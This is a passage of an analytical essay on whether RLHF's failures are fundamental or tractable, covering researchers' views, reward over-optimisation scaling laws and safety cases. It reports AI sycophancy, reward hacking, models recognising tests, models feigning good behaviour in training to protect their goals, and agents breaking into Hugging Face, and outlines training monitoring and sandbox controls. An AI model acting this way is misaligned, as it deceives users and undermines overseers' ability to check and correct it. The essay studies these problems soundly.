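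They differ more over the remedy. OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over bad behaviour even when user tests looked good. Mowshowitz welcomed this but pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. He also warned that adding new rewards can undo old fixes. OpenAI's remedies imply that sycophancy can be managed within this kind of training, while Shear expects it to return as long as users' reactions supply the reward.

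A company has an obvious interest in attributing a failure to its testing, because it can then keep its training method. But OpenAI also volunteered facts that strengthened its critics' case. Steven Adler, another former employee, thanked it for admitting plainly that it had run no tests for sycophancy. The facts OpenAI disclosed changed a great deal between the two posts, but its view that it could fix the problem stayed the same. In rhetoric of Tyndall's kind, the view would change while the facts stayed the same.

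"Sycophancy" can become a persuasive definition. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode uses the word for a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. OpenAI described the behaviour as overly flattering or agreeable. Anyone who adopts the *Tech Brief*'s definition accepts the critics' account of the cause before looking at how the model was trained. OpenAI's wording leaves the cause open, which is also in the company's interest.

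John Pressman, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thought that OpenAI had disclosed too little about the training for outsiders to tell whether the failure was a blunder in releasing the model or something much worse. His complaint applies to both the "fundamental" and "tractable" labels, because an outsider who doesn't know how OpenAI weighted its rewards can't say how far better weights would have reduced the flattery.

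### Looking for shifting labels and double standards

The charge would look stronger if people changed a label to suit the audience while the facts stayed the same, as Tyndall did, or if they held opponents to a stricter standard than their own side. It would look weaker if people changed their labels when the evidence changed, if people with the same interests disagreed, or if people chose labels that went against their own interests.

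The label shifts most clearly in the trilemma paper, which calls RLHF's failures necessities near the start but later says that current systems have vast room to improve. This looks more like overstatement than an attempt to tell two audiences different things, but either way, someone who reads only the opening will come away with a much stronger claim than someone who reads the whole paper.

A possible double standard appears in Pope's dispute with Yudkowsky. In the podcast, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't call it difficult to align an AI with basic notions of morality. He said the difficult task was getting it to copy a strawberry, down to the cells, without destroying the world. Pope objected that nobody could raise a person to care only about copying a strawberry. He thought Yudkowsky was demanding a technique that could give a system any goal, however strange, when developers only need to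 instil values for which people have left plenty of examples.

Yudkowsky's standard is strict, but he doesn't claim that any rival method meets it, so he isn't holding his own side to an easier one. The disagreement is about which standard matters for safety, and each man can defend his answer without knowing the other's motives.

Casper and colleagues come closer to a double standard, because they call a problem fundamental if RLHF can't fully solve it but recommend other safeguards that are also imperfect. They can justify this as defence in depth. Their labels also don't consistently disfavour RLHF. They could have made RLHF look worse by requiring it to eliminate every problem, which would have turned most of the 13 tractable problems into fundamental ones. Instead, they described those problems as grounds for optimism.

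The labels don't simply follow policy. *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, surveys researchers who don't divide neatly into those who think alignment is hard and want restraint and those who think it's manageable and want to continue. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and author of a standard AI textbook, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't achieve it without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, thinks that political will for international coordination and more investment in safety could cut the risk from misaligned AI to about 7%.

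| Person | View of the difficulty | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Current methods can't align superhuman AI | Stop building it |
| Russell | Safe AI is possible | Regulate companies |
| Greenblatt | The risk depends heavily on effort | Coordinate internationally and invest in safety |
| Evan Hubinger (Anthropic) | Alignment remains hard and unsolved | Do more research on the hardest parts |
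| Jan Leike (Anthropic) | Alignment increasingly looks solvable | Keep working, with help from AI |

The views and recommendations are related, as we would expect of people who act on their beliefs. But Russell's case for regulation depends on alignment being possible, because a regulator can require companies to meet a safety standard only if there is some way to meet it. Someone can therefore call alignment solvable and argue for restraint, or call it unsolved and argue for a larger research budget at a company that continues to build models.

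Some people have also chosen labels against their professional interests. Safety researchers usually gain funding and attention when the problem looks worse. Yet Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer. David Dalrymple, who commented on Shlegeris's post as davidad, runs a research programme at a British government agency. In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even without further progress on alignment.

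### Disagreement inside Anthropic

Anthropic is a useful test because its researchers share an employer, a product and access to much of the same evidence. In its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company wrote that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. In its optimistic scenario, existing techniques such as RLHF are already largely sufficient. In its pessimistic scenario, the problem can't be solved, and Anthropic's job is to gather the evidence and warn institutions so they can prevent anyone from building dangerous AI.

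This statement openly connects the labels to policy, but in the reverse of the order that the charge alleges. The company would first find out how hard the problem is and then decide what to recommend. Anthropic might not actually raise the alarm about its own business, but outsiders can hold it to the promise in this statement.

By late 2025, Anthropic's researchers were giving different answers. Hubinger, who leads a team that tests the company's alignment work for weaknesses, wrote a memo for colleagues and published an adapted version as *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considered current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. He used his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial, through building the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to P versus NP, an open question in mathematics. Hubinger thought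 the problem would be at the easy end if developers only had to train away faults that they could easily detect, but he saw little evidence to rule out the Apollo level.

His main reason was that people can still read what models do and spot their mistakes, so nobody has yet faced the hard version of the problem. He also worried that training models to pursue long-term goals in the world, such as running a business for profit, could reward them for acquiring resources and influence, and that a model with goals of its own might behave well in training to protect those goals. In early 2024, he had put the chance of catastrophe from that source at 20–25%.

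He had also given a 5–10% chance that the first round of training on text would itself produce a dangerously misaligned system. By late 2025 he had lowered that to 1–5%, because models had grown considerably and the problem hadn't appeared. An advocate who only wanted alarming numbers would have had no reason to lower the estimate.

In January 2026, Leike published a more hopeful assessment, *Alignment is not solved*, with the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable". In 2025, he had written a memo inside Anthropic because he was nervous about deception and cheating in new models, but he now thought the memo "didn't age well". He based his change of mind largely on automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour from the model under test and another judges the results. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released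 in May. Simple additions to the training data had also nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, in which models acted against their users' interests in tests.

Leike wrote a worried memo for colleagues and a hopeful essay for the public, but the evidence had changed in between, and he told the public about the memo himself. A suspicious reader could still think he changed the label to suit his audience. Hubinger's case is a clearer test because he made nearly the same argument to both audiences within about a month and kept "unsolved" in the public title.

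Leike and Hubinger disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Leike also wrote that researchers were doing alignment "on easy mode", and that supervising models whose work people can't understand was still unsolved. His team had spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks without clear right answers and had made little progress. Both men want AI systems to take over much of alignment research. Leike was writing six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and neither man claimed that current models would always behave well.

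This disagreement is good evidence against the idea that an employer's interests dictate the label, but weaker evidence against boundary-work. Neither man recommends that companies stop building more capable models, and "hard, but researchers can make progress" and "solvable, if we keep working" both justify a well-funded alignment team at a company that continues to build them. Hubinger's priorities, which include interpretability and scalable oversight, are largely work that Anthropic already does.

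Garriga-Alonso thought Hubinger too pessimistic, and another outside commenter thought him far too optimistic. Garriga-Alonso replied that alignment was much easier than expected, because developers could fail many times and learn from each failure. The other commenter was responding to a comparison Hubinger had made between the values of Claude 3 Opus and those of an ordinary person. Hubinger had written that if both were somehow developed to their ideal form, the choice would be close and he would probably choose Claude's. The commenter replied that the model had covered "not more than one millionth" of the distance, and compared Anthropic's researchers to the builders of BACON, an early program that searched data for patterns. Those builders had thought very highly of their results and had not known that, in the commenter's ironic phrase, "a few additional engineering difficulties" lay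 ahead.

Some of the persuasion here came from the word "aligned". Hubinger used it for models that behave well where people can check. The commenter defined it by what a model would choose if its options and abilities were expanded without limit, and by that definition good behaviour today is almost no evidence of alignment. "Aligned" implies approval, so each definition attaches that approval to a different achievement. Hubinger at least said that his comparison depended on how the imagined development worked, and that good behaviour now shouldn't make people confident about the future.

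### Why a motive doesn't refute a claim

People can find a motive behind almost any statement about AI. They can accuse a developer of wanting to sell models if it says alignment is going well, and of wanting to look responsible or advertise how powerful its models are if it says alignment is hard. They can accuse a critic who says RLHF can't work of wanting a grant for something else. Because the charge fits almost any statement, it doesn't help distinguish honest speakers from dishonest ones.

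Even a real motive doesn't make a claim false. A glazier who says a window is cracked may want to sell a new one, but the householder can look at the window. His motive matters if she can't. Suppose he would report a crack 90% of the time if there was one and 60% of the time if there wasn't. If she thought a crack was 50% likely beforehand, his report should raise her estimate to 60%. If the report came instead from a neighbour with nothing to sell, who would also report a real crack 90% of the time but would wrongly report one only 5% of the time, her estimate should rise to about 95%.

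Anyone with enough mathematics can check the theorems on reward hacking without trusting the people who proved them. Leike's evidence of progress requires more trust, because it comes largely from Anthropic's audits of its own models, with an AI system as the judge. He calls the audits very imperfect and notes that some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Anthropic's interest in a good result is a reason to want independent audits, but it is not evidence that the results are wrong.

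Readers of Leike's essay responded in both ways. One wrote that the major companies can't help but "race ahead and take shortcuts" with safety. That comment is about the companies' incentives and does not address Leike's argument.

Another reader attacked Leike's plan to build an AI system that does alignment research as well as people do. The reader argued that human researchers catch one another's errors partly because different groups make different mistakes, while many copies of one model may all make the same mistake. The reader added that research requires judgement throughout, from choosing what to plot to choosing which result to pursue, so nobody could check every judgement separately, and that errors might become more common as models move beyond work for which people have left good examples. If the reader is right, Leike's plan has a serious problem whatever his motives. Researchers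 can begin to test the objection by measuring how often copies of a model make the same mistakes.

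## Attempts to repair or replace the distinction

Most complaints about the survey's labels concern information that the labels leave out. They don't specify how far a developer must reduce a problem, which methods she may use, or what kind of system she is training. One repair is to add that information. No one appears to have published such a repair for RLHF, so this version is a reconstruction:

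*No method in class M can bring problem P below level L on systems of capability C within budget B.*

Someone who thinks the problem is tractable would claim the opposite, that at least one method in the class can do it.

The level L is the standard of success, which might be zero failures or a tolerable failure rate. Shlegeris's narrow and broad senses of RLHF are two choices of M, and Segerie varied C when he sorted problems by what would happen as models grew. The budget B can include time as well as money. Forecasts of a fix would then have a deadline, which the survey's forecasts lack.

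Stating the parameters also shows how far a result extends. If no method can get a failure rate below 5%, none can get it below 1%. A limit on a class of methods applies to every subset of that class, and a limit that applies with a large budget also applies with a smaller one. The reverse doesn't hold, so an experiment with unaided evaluators can't establish a limit on evaluators who have AI assistants. Results also don't automatically carry over from weak systems to strong ones.

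### Three of the survey's problems, rewritten

The table rewrites three problems that the survey calls fundamental. The numbers are invented.

| Survey's problem | A claim with its parameters stated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks too difficult for humans to evaluate | If unaided evaluators spend ten minutes on each answer, no form of RLHF can train today's models so that they accept fewer than 5% of wrong answers to hard programming problems | Testable |
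| Cost against quality of feedback | No form of RLHF can collect unlimited feedback of the highest quality on a finite budget | Trivial |
| Reward hacking | No form of RLHF with an imperfect reward model can make a chatbot better than the model it started from | False |

Researchers could test the first claim with programming problems whose answers they know. They would train a model, show its answers to evaluators and measure the share of wrong answers that the evaluators accept. One training method that got this share below 5% would refute the claim. Nobody could run this test on a system that outperforms every expert.

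The second claim is true of anything that people buy. It becomes informative once it specifies an amount of money and a result. A researcher who had worked on WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions with citations from web pages, wrote on a forum that its evaluators spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison. At $20 an hour, $1 million would pay for 50,000 hours, or 300,000 such comparisons. Someone could then claim that, with $1 million of feedback, no form of RLHF can keep a chatbot accurate throughout 95% of its hundred-turn conversations. A company could test whether that is true.

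The third claim is false because the class of methods includes those that stop early, and a modest amount of training on an imperfect reward model can improve a chatbot. Casper and colleagues make the weaker claim that "strong optimization pressure" on an imperfect measure "tends to" produce poor results. At the other extreme, the claim that no useful imperfect reward can exclude every harmful step is close to what Skalse and co-workers proved for continuous ranges of policies. Developers need to know how strong the optimisation can be before it does harm, which is a question between these two extremes.

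### How much optimisation a reward can withstand

Some people have proposed measuring how much optimization a reward can withstand before it produces unintended results, instead of classifying the problem as fundamental or tractable. The idea came up in the forum discussion in which a commenter saw no "principled distinction" between RLHF and other standard reinforcement learning. Another participant answered that a method doesn't have to be new in principle to be progress. They argued that RLHF's rewards can "withstand more optimization" than earlier reward functions could, and that better RLHF and debate should raise the amount further. They thought the main crux was whether it would come anywhere near what people need to automate most alignment research.

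The commenter was not persuaded. Rewarding a system when a person approves is how people train animals, and the commenter called it the oldest idea in reinforcement learning. They accepted that it probably leads to fewer bad outcomes than a hand-written reward, but thought it left the overall dynamics of the problem unchanged. Debate seemed to them like a real advance.

The WebGPT researcher objected to a different part of the argument, the claim that RLHF meant paying online workers to think for a few seconds. WebGPT's evaluators had a 17-page manual and had to pass a trial, and collecting their judgements took about a third of the project's effort. The commenter apologised and changed "seconds" to "minutes". By the end, the commenter thought they both expected feedback from people with little context to stop working as models improved, but differed over how far improving the feedback would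 change the problem. A graded measure suits that disagreement because it can show whether a better evaluator allows a little more safe optimisation or a lot.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already measured something like this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

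They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the trained policy has moved from the starting model:

KL = average, over outputs *x* of the trained policy, of log( new probability of *x* / starting probability of *x* )

The KL divergence is zero if training changes nothing. Keeping the best-scoring of 1,000 outputs gives a KL of about 6, and keeping the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

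For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the results:

true reward = *d* ( α − β log *d* ),  where *d* = √KL

The true reward is the gold model's score, set to zero for the starting model. The constant α sets how much this score improves with distance, and β sets how quickly the smaller reward model's errors cancel the improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep preferring longer answers after extra length stops helping.

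The true reward peaks where the slope of the curve, α − β log *d* − β, is zero. That happens at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), and the reward there is β times *d*. The table shows two examples with illustrative values, both using α = 1.

| Distance *d* | KL | True reward if β = 0.5 | True reward if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 64 | −0.32 | 1.35 |

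The true reward peaks at 1.36 at a KL of about 7 when β = 0.5, and at 1.79 at a KL of about 20 when β = 0.4. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β and almost the same α, so they could be optimised further before the true reward fell. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

The curve describes both reward hacking and overfitting by the policy with one quantity, although the survey labels them differently. Gao and colleagues calculate that the true reward rises by β*d* log *k* if developers divide the same distance into *k* rounds and train a new reward model on fresh feedback before each. With β = 0.5, one run to a distance of 4 gives a true reward of 1.23, while four rounds of distance 1 give 1.00 each, or 4.00 in total. The true reward still peaks, but at four times the distance. The calculation assumes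 that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail if the rounds become too short.

### Later work on the curve

The same curve describes methods that the survey's definition of RLHF excludes. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and similar methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. They found that the curve fitted with half the error of a simple quadratic. A developer who switches to DPO can therefore still train too far.

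Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min[ KL, log(1 + 2*pN*) ] )

Here σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, *N* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so the developer could gain from more optimisation while the KL is smaller. Once the data term is smaller, more optimisation can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

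This is the closest the literature comes to the reconstructed claim with its parameters filled in. It specifies a level, a limit on the number of comparisons and a class of methods. The class includes every way of fitting a reward model to those comparisons and any method that uses them directly. It also shows that, when data are the limit, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

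Under the same rule, the trade-off between cost and quality looks mild. A developer with $1 million could buy 300,000 ten-minute comparisons or 50,000 hour-long ones. If 2*p* is 1 and data are the limiting factor, choosing the longer comparisons lowers the maximum gain by only about 7%. The trade-off is still inherent, as the survey's label implies, but a developer might accept it in return for more careful judgements.

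The proof assumes that nothing can be learned from a comparison about answers outside it, whereas developers train reward models to generalise to new answers. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the rule on prompts that the reward models hadn't seen, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted well, although for the smallest reward model a logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of a logarithm. They too used a large reward model in place of people, and selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy.

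They also cite work in which groups of reward models, or deliberately pessimistic scores, reduced over-optimisation. According to the title of one study, such groups "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". A graded measure can record how much the groups helped, whereas a binary label would reflect only the improvement or only the reward hacking that remained.

KL does not yet work as a common scale for all methods, though. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than picking the best of many outputs does to achieve the same improvement. A policy can also move far in directions unrelated to the reward, or change its behaviour greatly with a small, well-aimed adjustment. Comparing RLHF with a hand-written reward would require some other measure of effort.

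### RLHF as a first step

Paul Christiano sees RLHF as a "basic solution", a view that orders the problems by when researchers should work on them. In a forum essay about his 2017–2020 work on RLHF, he recalled that most machine-learning researchers he had talked to before that work thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, so they took little interest in the deeper difficulties. The more elaborate methods he envisioned also depended on expensive feedback, so nobody could try them until the basic version worked.

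Those methods included adversarial training and iterated amplification, in which people use a model's help to judge questions too hard for them alone. Christiano wrote of RLHF's "fundamental difficulties", and thought that solving the tractable problems would give a good chance of aligning "modestly superhuman AI" and help with the harder problems later. He used much the same words as the survey, but to describe successive stages of work. On this view, a difficulty that RLHF can't overcome is a reason to begin the next stage, whether or not people call it RLHF.

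A sequence requires some estimate of when the next stage will be ready, and Christiano misjudged this once. He expected debate and related methods to start producing interesting results with a smaller version of GPT-3, but later wrote that he was off by about two orders of magnitude. If the basic solution makes AI commercially successful before the harder methods work, companies may release more capable systems with only the first stage in place.

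One critic made a version of this argument in the comments on the essay. The critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and thought ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI closer by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano estimated one to four weeks, and thought good training on example conversations would have had a very similar effect to RLHF. Even if he is right about the speed, a company that has finished the first stage still has to find out whether its product is safe without the second. Christiano didn't treat progress on RLHF as proof of safety, and wrote that people should reject any vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment and justify each project by the failures it addresses.

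### Arguing that one system is safe enough

A company deciding whether to release a model could skip classifying RLHF's problems and argue directly that the model is safe enough. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases for AI, using a definition from the UK AI Safety Institute that also ties the conclusion to a given application and environment. Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible and suggests aiming for a checkable argument that puts an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

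OpenAI applied the idea to training in September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

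OpenAI's guidelines treat reward hacking as a risk that developers must manage at several points. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should fix training tasks that reward exploits and adjust graders to penalise models that try them. They should also attack their own sandboxes (the isolated environments where models run) to find gaps, keep records that agents can't alter, and monitor agents closely enough to pause a run before it does harm. A developer could follow all of these guidelines without deciding whether reward hacking is fundamental or tractable. Most of the measures would matter either way, because they limit the damage from whatever reward hacking remains.

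A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Someone who calls a problem tractable can point to a possible future fix, but a safety case has to rest on evidence about the current system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and reported that it now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Outsiders would need to see the arguments to judge how demanding those reviews are.

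Safety cases can't fully replace the survey's labels, which Casper and colleagues intended to guide research as well as releases. If reviewers reject a safety case because the model exploits its graders, the company knows it shouldn't proceed, but it still has to decide whether to improve its reward model or look for another training method. That decision requires a forecast of what better RLHF can achieve, which the labels were meant to provide.

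### Problems with the alternatives

A policymaker may reasonably complain that a claim with five parameters is too complicated to use. Even one parameter can cause trouble, as it does in a proposal OpenAI made in late 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

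They proposed to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. If regulators can't yet agree on a measure of capability, they will struggle to write one into a rule alongside four other parameters.

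Regulators manage comparable complexity in medicine. They approve a drug for a particular illness, dose, and group of patients, and most people only need to know that it is approved. A safety standard for AI could work the same way, with the parameters in the technical document and a simple verdict on the front. The verdict would depend on stated conditions that a company or a critic could challenge.

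Many of those conditions are unknown, however. Nobody can state in advance how capable the next model will be or what failure rate its users will tolerate. The labels "fundamental" and "tractable" don't resolve this uncertainty, since someone who calls a problem fundamental without mentioning capability doesn't know how capability affects it either. Leaving a parameter blank at least shows researchers what to measure. Guessing a value is riskier, because people can trust a precise-looking number more than the evidence justifies.

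Researchers need the true reward to draw the over-optimisation curve, and Gao and colleagues had one only because they chose a reward model to stand in for it. They point out that their experiments therefore leave out any mismatch between the labels people give and what people actually want. A developer whose evaluators can't judge an answer can't plot its true quality. She can measure how much optimisation her reward withstands on tasks that people can check, but the survey's concern about difficult tasks is about those that people can't check.

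A smooth curve can also fail to show a limit that appears only at high capability. Gao and colleagues compared policies of two sizes and found that the larger one didn't over-optimise more. But they thought none of their models was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that their scaling laws might not hold once models could. They also cited experiments by Pan and colleagues in which behaviour changed abruptly in some settings as agents became more capable.

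Suppose a company finds that its rewards withstand a KL of 10 in one generation of models, 20 in the next and 40 in the third. This steady progress might continue, but it gives little warning if the fourth generation is the first that can recognise what its evaluators will miss. A claim that specifies the system's capability would at least limit the company's evidence to the three generations it has tested.
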